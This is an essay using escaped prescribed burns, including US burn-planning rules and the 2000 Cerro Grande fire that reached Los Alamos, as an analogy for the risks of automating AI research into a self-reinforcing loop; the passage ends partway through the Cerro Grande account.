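# Lessons from escaped prescribed burns for deliberately starting self-reinforcing AI processes

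## What a prescribed burn is and why AI research is compared with one

A prescribed burn is a fire that an institution lights on purpose, under a written plan, usually to remove fuel that would feed a worse fire later. The U.S. Forest Service, which manages the country's national forests, lights about 4,500 a year across some 1.3 million acres, according to its *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022). Nearly all go to plan, but a single escape can devastate a community. A burn has escaped when it leaves its planned area or when its crew can no longer control it with the planned means.

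AI research automation means having AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems. It resembles a prescribed burn because both processes can produce more of what drives them, and people start both deliberately, expecting to keep them within bounds. Land agencies have long experience with prescribed burns, and investigators have documented their failures in detail. AI companies have much less experience with automating research.

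### Why land agencies light fires

Many American forests and grasslands depend on fire. More than a century of putting fires out has left a lot of them overgrown, and drought and a warming climate make the accumulated fuel more dangerous. A wildfire in such a forest can strip both the canopy and the ground cover, while a low fire in cool, damp weather burns mostly the undergrowth. The main purpose of prescribed burning is to reduce fuel, but the U.S. Forest Service's *Prescribed Fire* also lists limiting pests and disease, removing invasive plants, improving habitat and returning nutrients to the soil. *Forest Service professionals prepare for a prescribed burn* (Avitt, 2023) describes firefighters working from previously treated ground to stop the Cameron Peak Fire of 2020 and the Caldor Fire of 2021.

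The evidence that burning works is fairly strong. *Tamm review* (Davis and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies from conifer forests in the western United States and found that burning, or thinning followed by burning, cut the severity of later wildfires by 62 to 72 percent. The benefit fell by more than half where the wildfire came over ten years after treatment. *The air pollution benefits of low-severity fire* (Higuera-Mendieta and Burke, 2026) used two decades of satellite data on California and found a larger effect, a 92 percent drop in the probability of very severe wildfire. It measured mild wildfires as a stand-in for prescribed burns, so its figure is only indirect evidence about deliberate burning. *Effect of recent prescribed burning and land management on wildfire burn severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that burns reduced fine smoke particles by a net 14 percent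 even after counting their own smoke, which is the usual objection to burning.

An agency deciding whether to burn is therefore comparing the risk of burning with the risk of not burning. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Standards for Prescribed Fire Planning and Implementation* (2022), the common rulebook of the federal land agencies, warns planners against assuming that doing nothing is the safest choice. The people who lit the fires that escaped were trying to prevent bigger ones, and they had reasons to think that delay was also risky.

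### From plan to patrol

Planning takes three to twelve months, according to Avitt. A planner qualified to run a burn of that difficulty describes the terrain and vegetation, models how fire would behave, and writes the prescription, which sets the range of humidity, wind, fuel moisture and other measured conditions in which the crew may light the fire. A second qualified person reviews the plan. The agency administrator, often a forest supervisor, district ranger or park superintendent, then approves it and separately authorizes ignition for a set period.

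After that, everyone waits for a burn window, a period when forecast conditions fall within the prescription. Windows usually come in spring, fall and winter, and they can close quickly. When one opens, the person in charge that day, called the burn boss, gets a local forecast and briefs the crew. The burn boss must also complete and sign the go/no-go checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions, before anyone lights a fire. Any "no" stops the burn. The crew then lights a test fire, a small fire meant to show how the whole unit will burn, and if the result looks right, they light the rest.

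Some of the crew spread the fire while others keep it inside the planned area. Agencies call the second group and their equipment holding resources. If holding is not enough, contingency resources are available, which are extra crews and engines either on site or within a stated response time. After the last ignition, crews mop up, which means putting out smoldering material, especially near the edge, and they patrol the perimeter until the agency declares the fire out. If the fire escapes and the extra crews cannot bring it back under control, an official named in the plan makes a wildfire declaration, the formal decision that the burn is now a wildfire and that the agency will suppress it.

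### The threshold

In a self-reinforcing process, each event can cause more events of the same kind. Whether the process grows or dies out depends mainly on whether each event causes more than one new event on average.

Spot fires make the point concretely. A spot fire is a new fire that starts where embers land beyond the main fire. Suppose each spot fire starts 0.8 new ones on average. The first leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, then 0.51, and the sum of the whole series is

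1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

If each fire starts an average of 0.8 new ones, one fire leads to about five in all, including the first, and the chain dies out. At 1.2, the average number of new fires grows each round, reaching about 6 in the tenth and 38 in the twentieth, and the chain can keep growing until fuel, weather or crews stop it. Even below the threshold of 1, the average total rises steeply as the rate gets close to it, from 10 fires at 0.9 to 100 at 0.99.

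These are averages, and chance matters a good deal when there are few fires. If embers start fires independently of one another, so that the count follows the standard Poisson distribution, the first fire starts no others 45 percent of the time at 0.8 and 30 percent of the time at 1.2. Even at 1.2, about 69 percent of chains that begin with a single fire burn out by chance, so one quiet burn is weak evidence that conditions were safe. But if ten spot fires start at 1.2, the chance that all ten chains burn out is about 2 percent.

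Crews can lower the average number of new spot fires that each spot fire starts. If they catch one in three before it throws embers of its own, the average drops from 1.2 to 0.8. Once spot fires outnumber the people available, the share they catch falls and the average climbs back over one, just when the most fire is on the ground. Holding a burn means keeping the average below one outside the control lines, while inside them the burn boss wants the fire to spread.

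In a real fire, unlike in the arithmetic, the average also changes, and a fire can cross the threshold just by getting bigger. *Models of Wildland Fire and Ember Spread* (Speer, Quaife and Sun, 2026) breaks spotting into a chain of factors: how many embers a fire produces, how far wind and the fire's own plume carry them, and how likely they are to ignite what they land on. The chance of ignition changes with temperature, humidity and time of day, while the number of embers grows with the fire. In an analysis of Australian fires that the paper discusses, a fire's area predicted spotting better than weather, terrain or fuel did, although Speer and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over exactly to other landscapes. Large fires also create their own winds, with updrafts that have exceeded 100 miles an hour and embers that have landed tens of miles away.

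A crew can't learn much about a fire's worst moments from its typical behavior either. In measurements of experimental prescribed fires, also in Speer and colleagues, the spread rate mostly followed a distribution with an average of half a meter per second, but rare readings exceeded ten meters per second.

### The AI research loop

AI research can form a similar loop: AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, and these do more research. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the idea more broadly, to cover both loops in which people still do almost all the work and loops in which AI does everything.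 Some of these loops would keep accelerating, while others would only speed research up by some multiple, or die out.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that two opposing forces determine whether a loop accelerates or slows down. Better AI systems add research effort, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates if the added effort more than makes up for the rising difficulty, but if it falls short, each round gains less than the one before.

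AI research can be described in the same terms as spot fires, though only as an illustration. Suppose one improvement in AI systems speeds up research enough to bring about 0.8 of another improvement of the same size. A single advance by human researchers would then eventually be worth about five, a large but limited gain. At 1.2, the gains would keep growing until something outside the loop intervened. Below the threshold of 1, a chain of spot fires goes out, whereas AI research continues at whatever pace its human researchers and their tools can sustain.

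Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing. They concluded that fully automating AI research would probably put the loop above the threshold even with no new computer hardware. Their estimate is only suggestive for a loop on fixed hardware, because they used the number of human researchers in the field as a rough proxy for effort, and computing power was also growing during the years they studied. They expect the loop to be slowed by the limit that available computers place on how many experiments can run at once, and by the time needed to train each new generation of system, which could be months. They think these constraints would not necessarily stop the loop, since better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power.

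Once a loop is over the threshold, how quickly it grows also depends on how long each round takes. Forethought calls this the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of disease and nuclear chain reactions. For many AI research loops, it may currently be months or even years.

Companies can close the loop in stages, automating one part of the research at a time. At first, AI writes code, summarizes papers or generates training data for a researcher who decides everything else. Next, AI systems run whole experiments, but people still choose which ones to run. In the last stage, the systems also formulate the questions, design the tests, judge the results and decide what to try next.

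Each handover removes a point where the process has to wait for a person, and the late handovers could matter more than the early ones. If people still do a tenth of the work in every round at their old pace, and nothing else can happen in the meantime, the round can become at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are. Automating that last tenth removes the limit. The human share of the work therefore slows the process, whether or not anyone kept it for safety. A company that has seen several stages go smoothly has seen them only while this limit was in place.

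Writers on AI risk have used other physical comparisons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the first nuclear pile and its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked of an intelligence explosion, "How could one achieve a controlled detonation?" Fire is in some ways a closer match. The builders of a pile set *k* by how they stack the uranium and graphite, and in the simple picture the neutrons do not change it. But a growing fire raises its own rate of spread, and a better AI system carries out the next round of research. Burning is also routine work that ordinary institutions do under budgets, schedules and public pressure, and someone usually has to write a report when it fails.

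### Learning from fires that got away

Escaped burns show what can go wrong when an institution deliberately starts a self-reinforcing process that it expects to contain. The institution had a plan, so an investigator can compare the plan with what happened. One well-documented escape is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, and it often shows how. For example, a reviewer may have approved a wrong description of the fuel, or the extra crews may have been too far away. In 2022, a U.S. Forest Service team read two decades of reviews of escaped burns and found both problems, along with pressure to get the work done and neglect of the vegetation just outside the planned area.

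Such a list does not show how often these factors lead to an escape. Suppose pressure to finish was present in nine out of ten escapes. If it was also present in nine out of ten successful burns, it does not distinguish the two groups, and a reader who saw only the escapes could not know that. The comparison is hard to make because the National Wildfire Coordinating Group requires a review when a burn becomes a declared wildfire but only encourages one when a burn succeeds. The same caution applies to the remark that almost every major prescribed fire disaster involved several failures at once. That may well be true and important, but an investigator who looked as hard at a successful burn would probably find several failures there too.

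The record of escaped burns consists largely of official investigations, which the responsible agency usually orders with the stated aim of preventing the next escape. They describe plans, weather and decisions in detail, and tend to emphasize causes that an agency can correct. They were written without AI in mind, so any parallel between an escape and an AI company's research is an inference unless it is attributed to a named source.

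## The United States rules for lighting a prescribed burn

The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) issued the federal agencies' common rulebook for prescribed burns in May 2022. Fire staff call it PMS 484, its catalogue number. An agency may adopt stricter rules but not looser ones. The 2022 edition is still current, and the National Interagency Fire Center's yearly handbook, *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), directs the federal fire agencies to use it. Those agencies include the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which the Interior Department formed in January 2026 by merging its fire programs.

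A planner fills in 21 numbered parts, on subjects ranging from objectives to radio frequencies, and the crew must follow the finished plan or get approval to amend it before ignition. The standard also contains "Lessons Learned" sidebars, which NWCG drew from earlier burns. NWCG does not treat them as policy, so a crew could disregard them and still comply with the standard. They contain much of the most useful advice, including advice on drought thresholds, misleading test fires and several things going wrong at once.

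The agency should weigh the risk of not burning in the environmental analysis that federal law requires for each project, which comes before the go/no-go checklist. The checklist has no question about the risk of waiting, even though a burn boss who cancels may lose the last good day of the season.

### Rating the burn and setting its limits

The planner rates the complexity of every burn as low, moderate or high, based on what the fire could damage and how hard it would be to prevent that damage. The planner makes a preliminary rating early on and a final one when the plan is nearly complete, since changes to the plan can reduce the risk. If the planner cannot reduce some high risks, the written rationale must discuss them. The planner, the technical reviewer and the agency administrator sign it.

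The complexity rating determines what qualifications the planner, reviewer and burn boss need. Only a Type 1 burn boss, the most senior of three grades, may run a high-complexity burn. A moderate-complexity burn needs at least a Type 2, and a Type 3 may run only low-complexity burns. NWCG describes the rating as a "subjective assessment" by experienced burn bosses, so it can be wrong. If the planner rates a burn too low, less experienced people may plan, review and run it.

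The prescription sets low and high limits, which may apply to the weather and the fuel or to the fire's own behavior, such as flame length. Both limits are needed because fuel that is too wet may not burn well enough to achieve anything, while fuel that is too dry may burn too fiercely to control or may kill trees that the agency wants to keep.

Keeping each measurement within its range may not be enough. If all of them are at the hot, dry or windy end at once, the fire may be more intense than the planner intended, and if they are all at the cool, damp end, it may not achieve the burn's purpose. NWCG therefore warns that in many cases a burn with all its measurements at their extremes is out of prescription. For illustration, suppose that moving humidity, wind or fuel moisture from the middle of its range to the dangerous end makes flames 40 percent longer, and that the effects multiply.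 Moving all three would make flames 1.4³, or about 2.7, times the expected length. A planner can account for this with a table that shows the predicted fire for each combination of conditions, which the standard recommends but does not require.

The planner must also model how fire would behave in the vegetation next to the project area and anywhere embers might reach. Computer models can be wrong about particular kinds of vegetation, and a planner may override them, but only with evidence from earlier fires or observed fire behavior.

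The burn boss must get a weather forecast for the site or the local area before ignition, and a new one on every day of ignition and any other day when the fire is actively spreading. The forecast determines how many people should stay to hold, mop up or patrol. Some burns have become wildfires after forecasters predicted a change in the weather but nobody told the burn boss, who therefore had no reason to add staff or change the shifts.

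Drought needs a separate threshold because wind and humidity reflect only the day's weather, while logs, deep litter and living plants dry out over weeks or months. A cool, humid morning after a dry winter can fall within the prescription even though the heavy fuel is dry enough to burn for days. For long burns, NWCG suggests choosing a drought indicator suited to the area and setting a level of concern. Its example uses the Keetch-Byram Drought Index, an estimate of soil dryness that runs from 0 to 800. Above 600, a strong front, a shift to gusty wind or another such event is more likely to turn the burn into a wildfire. This advice appears only in a sidebar, so a plan can meet the standard without a drought threshold.

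### Review and authorization

A technical reviewer, who must not be the plan's author, then reviews the plan. The reviewer must be, or have been, qualified to run a burn of that complexity, and at least one of the author and reviewer must hold a current qualification. The reviewer marks each part of the plan satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and checks whether the predicted fire behavior is reasonable and whether the plans for ignition, holding and contingency fit the vegetation inside and outside the unit.

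This review is only partly independent, because the reviewer may work in the same office as the plan's author. NWCG encourages offices to use outside reviewers and recommends that each office send at least one moderate- or high-complexity plan out for review every year. It also notes that the reviewer may need to visit the site if a burn is near homes or highly complex, but may work from documents alone for other burns. A reviewer who sees only the plan can find a calculation that does not follow from the description of the fuel, but is much less likely to find that the description is wrong.

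If the review is favorable, the agency administrator can approve the plan. Authorizing ignition requires a separate signature, and the administrator is not supposed to sign both at once. Months can pass between the two signatures, and the second gives the administrator a reason to look at the burn again.

The form for this step is in the plan template that NWCG (2021) publishes alongside the standard. It lists eight matters that the administrator should discuss with the burn boss or the local fire management officer before signing. The first is whether anything has changed since the plan was approved, such as drought, insect damage or new houses nearby. Others are whether the preparation is complete, whether the crew can meet all the plan's conditions, and whether other fires could interfere. The last two are easier to settle before the burn than during an escape: when the administrator wants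 to be told that contingency actions have begun, and what they expect of a decision to declare a wildfire.

The administrator then writes in a start date and an end date. If the crew has not begun ignition by the end date, it needs a new authorization. The administrator, the burn boss and the fire management officer negotiate the length of this period, and the standard sets no maximum. A long period lets a crew use a short burn window even when the administrator is away, but the crew may then light the fire weeks after anyone discussed the conditions. After its 2022 review, the Forest Service cut the period to 24 hours, the journalist Patrick Lohmann reported.

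A prescribed burn needs another approval when wildfires elsewhere are tying up the country's crews. Federal agencies rate this strain using national preparedness levels, which run from 1 to 5. At levels 4 and 5, according to the National Interagency Fire Center, an official above the local office must approve the burn and should consider whether local crews can manage without outside help. A Forest Service burn also needs the regional forester's approval if forecasters rate the fire danger "extreme" in its county or a neighboring one.

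### The go/no-go checklist

The burn boss completes and signs a new checklist for each day of ignition. The first item is whether conditions in or next to the unit have changed in a way the prescription did not account for. If they have, the burn can go ahead only with an approved amendment to the plan or a determination that no amendment is needed. The form does not specify who may make that determination.

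Nine questions follow in the NWCG template, which in slightly simplified wording are:

1. Does the crew have all the permits and clearances?
2. Has the agency made all the required notifications?
3. Has the crew completed or addressed all the preparation in the plan, and has someone checked it?
4. Does the burn boss have all the required current and projected weather forecasts, and are they favorable?
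5. Do conditions meet every limit in the prescription?
6. Does the burn meet all the smoke management requirements?
7. Are all the planned people and equipment on site, available and working?
8. Has someone checked the contingency resources for that day's work, and are they available?
9. Has everyone had a briefing on the objectives, their assignments, the hazards, the escape routes and the safety zones?

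These are mostly questions of fact. Another person could check the burn boss's answers by looking at the permits, counting the engines and reading the instruments. The word "favorable" leaves some room for opinion about the forecast, and "addressed" is a weaker requirement than "completed". If any answer is "no", the crew may not light even the test fire.

After the test fire, the burn boss answers the last question, which is whether, in their own judgment, the crew can carry out the burn according to the plan and the burn will meet its objective. The answer is a prediction, so no one can check it that day. On the shorter checklist in NWCG (2002), two decades earlier, the burn boss gave this opinion before the test fire. Asking for it afterward is better because the burn boss has then seen some of the fuel burn. The older checklist also lacked the opening question about changed conditions.

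The nine factual questions compare the situation on the day of the burn with the plan, so they cannot be used to find errors in the plan itself. If the planner described the fuel incorrectly or set the humidity limit too low, a burn boss can truthfully answer yes to all nine and still light a dangerous fire. The opening question offers some protection, but it covers only changes, and someone has to notice them. NWCG therefore advises the burn boss to consult the people in charge of ignition and holding before deciding to go, and to end the briefing by asking what everyone might be missing. Agencies can also add questions and signatures to the form.

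### The test fire

Every plan must provide for a test fire, and the crew must record the result. The test fire should be in a place that represents the rest of the unit and where the crew can easily control it. These aims can conflict. A flat, damp corner beside a road is safe partly because fire burns gently there. In many cases, the burn boss may treat the first part of the main ignition as the test, and on later days of a long burn may rely on the fire already burning.

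Most of NWCG's warnings about the test fire concern results that make the burn look safer than it will be. In a cooler or moister spot, or in different fuel, the flames may be shorter and spread more slowly than they will elsewhere. A test early in the day can lead a burn boss to underestimate the fire in the afternoon, when the air is usually warmer and drier. Lighting the test in a different pattern from the one in the ignition plan can also give a misleading result, because the pattern and timing affect how quickly a fire builds up.

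Small tests are least informative about burns that crews light from the air. An aircraft can start so many fires across a large area that they interact and burn almost as one, which firefighters call mass ignition. Wind largely controls the flames in a small fire, but the energy of a mass ignition can exceed that of the wind. The fire's intensity then rises quickly, and it can lift large burning embers and overwhelm the holding crew. A test fire shows how easily the fuel ignites and how it burns over a small area, but it cannot show what happens once the fire is large enough for its own energy to control its behavior. A larger test fire would show more of this but would be harder to control.

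A burn boss should therefore give more weight to a bad result than a good one. If a small fire in an easy spot is hard to control, the rest of the unit will probably be worse. If the small fire is easy to control, the burn boss has learned only that the fuel burns gently in that spot, at that hour and at that scale.

### Holding the fire and preparing for failure

The holding plan sets the minimum people and equipment for each phase of the burn until the agency declares the fire out. The planner may state this minimum as a rate of work, such as how much fireline the crew can build in an hour, so that the burn boss can substitute one kind of crew for another. If the crew falls below the minimum, the burn needs an amended plan. NWCG reports that a significant number of burns become wildfires during mop-up and patrol, and advises planners to consider in advance which conditions should call for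 a larger or smaller patrol.

Both the holding plan and the contingency plan must account for how fire would behave outside the unit. Inside the unit, the crew can partly control the fire's movement, for instance by lighting a strip that burns slowly into the wind. A fire that crosses the line may instead run with the wind through unprepared vegetation, spreading faster and with longer flames. Extra crews that would be sufficient inside the unit may then be too few. Natural barriers may also be temporary, since a green meadow that would stop a fire in spring may burn a few weeks later. The planner should therefore ask what conditions would make each barrier fail.

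The contingency plan covers unlikely events that would have severe consequences. Its main tool is the management action point, a limit set in advance that triggers a stated action. In the standard's example, for a place called Taylor Canyon, the trigger is fire that climbs into individual trees, throws embers across a river and a road, and takes hold on the far side. The crew should then consider starting to hold the fire along a ridge north of the Bear Creek subdivision, and the burn boss should consider whether to stop lighting and secure the burn. Someone should also contact the sheriff about a possible evacuation. Extra engines and firefighters must arrive within one to two hours, and the aim is to control the new fires within 12 hours. If no one acts, the fire would threaten the subdivision within 24 hours.

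A trigger is useful only if the crew can arrive and finish the work before the fire does the damage they are trying to prevent. In the example, the plan leaves about 12 hours to spare. But if the fire spread twice as fast as predicted, it would threaten the houses at about the time the crew expected to have it under control. NWCG tells planners to anticipate, because "if an action is forced, it may be too late." It also recommends using the word "consider" when listing actions, as the example does, so an action point requires someone to decide at a particular moment but does not guarantee that they will act.

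Throughout each phase, the burn boss must confirm and record the contingency crews' availability and response times. If too few are available, the crew must secure the burn until replacements are found.

Planners may name the same contingency crew in several burn plans. Once that crew has gone to one fire, no other burn may count on it, and the burn boss at each of the others must find a replacement or secure the ignition. This rule prevents burns from relying on a crew that is already busy, but two burns can still need the crew in the same hour, especially since neighboring burns share the same weather. The local fire organization should judge whether the whole area has enough crews, given current and predicted fire danger and other fires in the region.

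Planners should also consider what would happen if two or three things went wrong at once, as NWCG believes happened in almost every major prescribed fire disaster. NWCG rates the probability as very low but the possible impact as extreme. The probability can be much higher if the failures have a common cause. Suppose a burn has three safeguards, each of which fails in about one burn in 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one burn in 8,000. Now suppose that one burn in 20 meets bad conditions, such as drought and an unexpected wind, and that each safeguard fails 60 percent of the time in those conditions and 2 percent of the time otherwise. Each safeguard still fails in about one burn in 20 overall, but all three fail together in about one burn in 90.

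These numbers are invented, but real safeguards share causes of failure. A dry spell can make the fuel more flammable, weaken a natural barrier and leave the contingency crew busy with another fire. The standard describes an optional exercise that could help a team find such connections. Before the burn, team members assume that the project has already failed and suggest plausible reasons why. The group should be as varied as possible and include the lowest-ranked person on the crew.

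### Declaring a wildfire

The official whom the plan names for the task must declare the burn a wildfire if either of these conditions holds:

- Conditions have exceeded the prescription, and neither holding nor contingency actions can secure the fire before the next burning period ends.
- The fire has spread outside the project area or is likely to, the contingency actions have failed or are likely to fail, and crews cannot contain the fire by the end of the next burning period.

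A burning period is the part of the day when fires spread fastest, typically from mid-morning to sunset. The burn boss and the agency administrator may also declare a wildfire if they have no other way to deal with a problem.

A fire crossing the line therefore does not by itself require a wildfire declaration. A crew that catches the fire in time can return to the plan and continue the burn. The project area may also be larger than the unit the crew is lighting, so a fire can spread beyond the unit and still be inside the project area. These rules make sense because small fires across the line are common and crews can often put them out quickly, but a count of declared wildfires will leave out many burns that briefly crossed the line.

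Both conditions require the official to forecast, during an emergency, whether the crew can regain control in time. The people best placed to advise are the ones who planned and lit the fire. NWCG observes that most burn bosses expect success, and many who had to declare a wildfire felt that their contingency plans had been inadequate. If the fire is outside the project area, however, the official does not have to wait for those plans to fail, because a likely failure is enough to meet the condition.

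Once someone declares a wildfire, an incident commander takes charge of the response, and the agency must later review what happened. The only other outcome that requires a review is a formal notice that the smoke violated air quality rules. Reviewers of a declared wildfire must examine the weather and the season leading up to it, whether the plan followed policy, and whether the crew followed the plan. They must also examine the qualifications of the key people, including the agency administrator who approved the burn. An agency administrator also starts the review, and NWCG recommends but does not require an independent team.

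## Cerro Grande, New Mexico, 2000: how a misrated burn reached Los Alamos

On the evening of May 4, 2000, under looser rules than today's, National Park Service staff lit a prescribed burn near the summit of Cerro Grande, a grassy peak in Bandelier National Monument in northern New Mexico. The town of Los Alamos and its nuclear weapons laboratory were about five miles away. Six days later, the fire burned into the town. It eventually covered about 48,000 acres, forced more than 18,000 people to evacuate and caused about $1 billion in damage, according to *Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire* (Hill, 2000), testimony from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor.

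The fire destroyed 235 structures in and around Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001). Hill counted about 280 homes destroyed or damaged and 40 laboratory structures destroyed. The Associated Press (2020) reported that no one died and that the fire did not reach the buildings that held radioactive material.

### The plan and its rating

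The park's staff planned to burn up to 1,000 acres in three phases: the grass near the summit, then the timber along the edges and on the drier slopes, and, weeks or months later, the wetter middle. Part of the area had burned in 1993, but the area was too damp to burn well, and 84 percent of the dead fuel by weight remained. Fall burns there had also failed, according to the Associated Press, so the managers chose spring, which is drier but windier.

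Mike Powell, the park's acting assistant fire management officer, wrote the burn plan and was the burn boss. The plan is in an appendix to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Investigation Report* (2000), which an interagency team completed two weeks after ignition. Powell wrote that escapes were "somewhat likely" but that fuel and terrain should limit their growth. He rated the consequences of failure as moderate, partly because there were no structures in the immediate area, and his precautions for Los Alamos dealt with smoke.

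Powell rated the burn's complexity on a worksheet. He gave each item, such as safety or threats to the boundary, a value for difficulty, multiplied each value by a weight, and added up the results. A total of 40 to 90 meant low complexity, 91 to 140 moderate, and 141 to 200 high. The values should have been 1, 3 or 5, but the guide on the Park Service's website listed them as 1, 2 and 3. Powell used that guide and got 87. The investigators calculated that the correct values would have given 137.

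The National Park Service board thought that a contractor had mistyped the numbers when making the web page, or that software had renumbered them automatically. All five federal fire agencies had access to the page, but nobody had reported the error. A total of 200, the maximum, requires fives, so with threes the highest possible total was about 120. A planner using the page could not have scored any burn as high complexity, however dangerous it was.

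The wrong scale only partly explains the rating. Two senior colleagues had already used their own judgment to raise the burn from low to moderate, and a score of 137 is still moderate, four points short of high. The board thought Powell had also underrated at least one of three items: threats to the boundary, fuel and fire behavior, and the burn's objectives. Raising any one of them on the correct scale would have made the burn high complexity.

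Even a high rating would not have required a larger crew or a more senior burn boss. No Park Service policy linked staffing to complexity, and fire officials told Hill that staffing a prescribed burn was "more art than science." The rule that only a Type 1 burn boss may run a high-complexity burn came later. Powell was a Type 2, and neither of the two Type 1 burn bosses at the site was in charge. The board believed that a high rating would probably have led managers to choose to send more people with more experience, which is plausible.

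### What people knew before ignition

Northern New Mexico had been in drought since the previous fall, and one local ski area never opened that winter. But the burn site was wetter than the region. One spring storm left 16 inches of snow there, and about a quarter inch of precipitation fell in the days before the burn. A week before ignition, the largest dead fuel had a moisture content of 12 percent, at the damp end of the range in Powell's prescription. The staff therefore had some evidence that the site was not too dry. But samples from the site could not show how dry the forest was between there and the town, and the board doubted that anyone had assessed the risk across that wider area.

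High Country News (2000) reported that a 1998 Forest Service study had put the chance of a fire entering the laboratory within five years at 30 percent. Hill noted that the windy season had begun and that four prescribed burns in the region had escaped in the previous two weeks.

The forecast called for mild conditions that night but a humidity of 13 to 15 percent the next day, at or below the prescription's minimum of 15. A fire behavior analyst working for the National Interagency Fire Center team still counted this as within the prescription. Powell had written that flame length and rate of spread, rather than the weather, would determine whether the burn was within its limits. That let him start a burn even if the next day's air might be too dry, as long as the flames were still small.

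The best-known warning is disputed. The Associated Press described a report that a fire official at the laboratory had told a Bandelier supervisor not to burn on May 4 because the fuel was unusually dry. The supervisor later described the remark as a passing comment, and the laboratory official agreed. Their agreement makes it hard to treat the remark as a clear warning that the park ignored, though both men may have had reasons to play it down.

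The Forest Service had suspended its own burning in the neighboring national forest that day. Hill testified that nobody told the park this before ignition. But both investigations record that a dispatcher raised the suspension with Powell beforehand. In the board's version, the dispatcher worried that a burn would send the public a mixed message, which is a weaker objection than calling the burn dangerous.

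Either Powell or Roy Weaver, the park's superintendent, could have canceled the burn. Weaver approved an amendment to the plan at 1 p.m. on the day of ignition, but he acknowledged to Hill's team that he was not technically competent to analyze the plan. Al King, the park's fire management officer, supervised Powell but worked under him that night as holding boss. The laboratory and the Forest Service could not veto the burn, because Park Service policy required the park only to notify its neighbors. The regional preparedness level was 3, and restrictions on burning began at 4.

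### The night of May 4

The crew lit the test fire at 7:20 p.m. About 20 people were on the mountain. Ten were from the Black Mesa crew, which the Northern Pueblo Agency had supplied, and the rest were from the Park Service. Some of the Park Service staff had been on duty since 7 a.m. The test fire behaved as expected, and at about 8 p.m. Powell decided to continue.

The crew began with a blackline, a strip burned in advance so that the main fire would have no fuel at the edge of the unit. They lit the grass and put out both sides of the strip with backpack pumps and tree branches. This was slow, and at about 9 p.m. Powell had the crew stop putting out the inner side, which let the fire burn downhill into the unit.

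The work went faster, but this departed from the plan and was hard to reverse. John Robertson, another fire behavior analyst on the investigation, concluded that the crew could no longer stop the fire from spreading down toward the timber. They had to keep extending the lines to stay ahead of it. The fire also moved across the slope toward the western boundary, where no one had dug a fireline, so at about 11:15 p.m. they started a second blackline there.

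Powell had planned for the Black Mesa crew to hold the fire overnight while the Park Service staff rested for the day shift. Around midnight, he decided the crew was too tired to continue and sent it down the mountain. When he learned that the crew members had not come prepared to stay the night, he let them go home. The Park Service staff took over the night shift, which left no one rested for the morning. By 2 a.m., according to Hill, six people remained on the fire.

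### The missing replacements

Powell drove to an office and called the Santa Fe dispatch center at about 3 a.m. He later said that he had tried to order a 20-person crew and a helicopter for the morning and that the dispatcher told him to call back. The dispatcher said Powell had only reported on the fire and said he would place an order in the morning. The others on the mountain assumed a crew was coming, and the National Park Service board faulted Powell for going off duty without confirming it. The board could not determine whose account of the call was right.

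Paul Gleason, a regional fire specialist who had come to observe, woke Powell at 6 a.m. and urged him to follow up on the order. At about 7:30, the supervising dispatcher told King that the park would have to declare a wildfire to get the crew. They got around this by ordering the crew for a wildfire elsewhere and diverting it to Cerro Grande.

The plan called for two crews to be available within four hours. The park's staff thought that any contingency crews they had confirmed would come when called, but the dispatch supervisor and the regional coordinators thought that contingency crews were only for burns that had become wildfires. Hill estimated that help began to arrive seven to nine hours after Powell's first request.

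A question on the plan's go/no-go checklist might have exposed the misunderstanding. The question was whether there was enough backup for an escape in the worst conditions, and whether there was a standing order with the dispatch center. Powell's team said they had discussed every item but did not fill in the checklist.

At about 10 a.m., Gleason took over as burn boss because Powell needed sleep. Soon afterward, the holding crew reported that fire had crept across the control line on the northeast side, which is called a slopover. Eight people and one engine were at the fire, and some of the eight had been working for more than 24 hours.

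The investigation's calculations show how quickly an adequate crew could become inadequate. In the conditions at ignition, containing a five-acre fire in timber required about 460 feet of fireline an hour, and the people on the mountain could build about 2,500. In the next afternoon's forecast conditions, it required about 1,850 feet an hour, about four times as much, and most of the burn crew had left. A fresh hotshot crew, one of the elite teams that fight wildfires, could have built about 2,600 feet an hour, but two firefighters watching a line could not have built nearly enough.

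A helicopter arrived at 10:30 a.m. and a hotshot crew between 11 a.m. and 12:30 p.m., depending on the account. At about 1 p.m., Gleason declared a wildfire, partly because the managers believed that the burn's budget would cover only one crew, one helicopter and one load of fire retardant, according to Robertson's analysis for the National Interagency Fire Center. There was no such limit. Crews eventually contained the slopover at 20 to 30 acres.

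### The fire that crews lit to contain the first one

Gleason, now the incident commander, and the park's managers considered two ways to stop the main fire. Crews could build a line directly across its lower edge, or they could fall back to the prepared lines on either side and to State Road 4 at the bottom, then burn the fuel in between. Gleason and the managers chose to fall back. Robertson reported that the direct line would have put crews among dangerous dead trees and needed more people than they had. Hill adds that they relied on fire partly because clearing wider breaks with bulldozers and chainsaws would have conflicted with a Park Service policy of limiting damage to natural resources.

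Crews burned along the east side starting late on May 5 and along the west side on the evening of May 6. The next morning, they burned along the road until 10 a.m., when wind blowing down the slope made them stop. Even so, a helicopter dropped more fire on the west side later that morning, when the wind was blowing at 15 to 20 miles an hour, according to Hill's chronology. Most of the 79 firefighters were on the east side, where the managers thought the danger was greatest.

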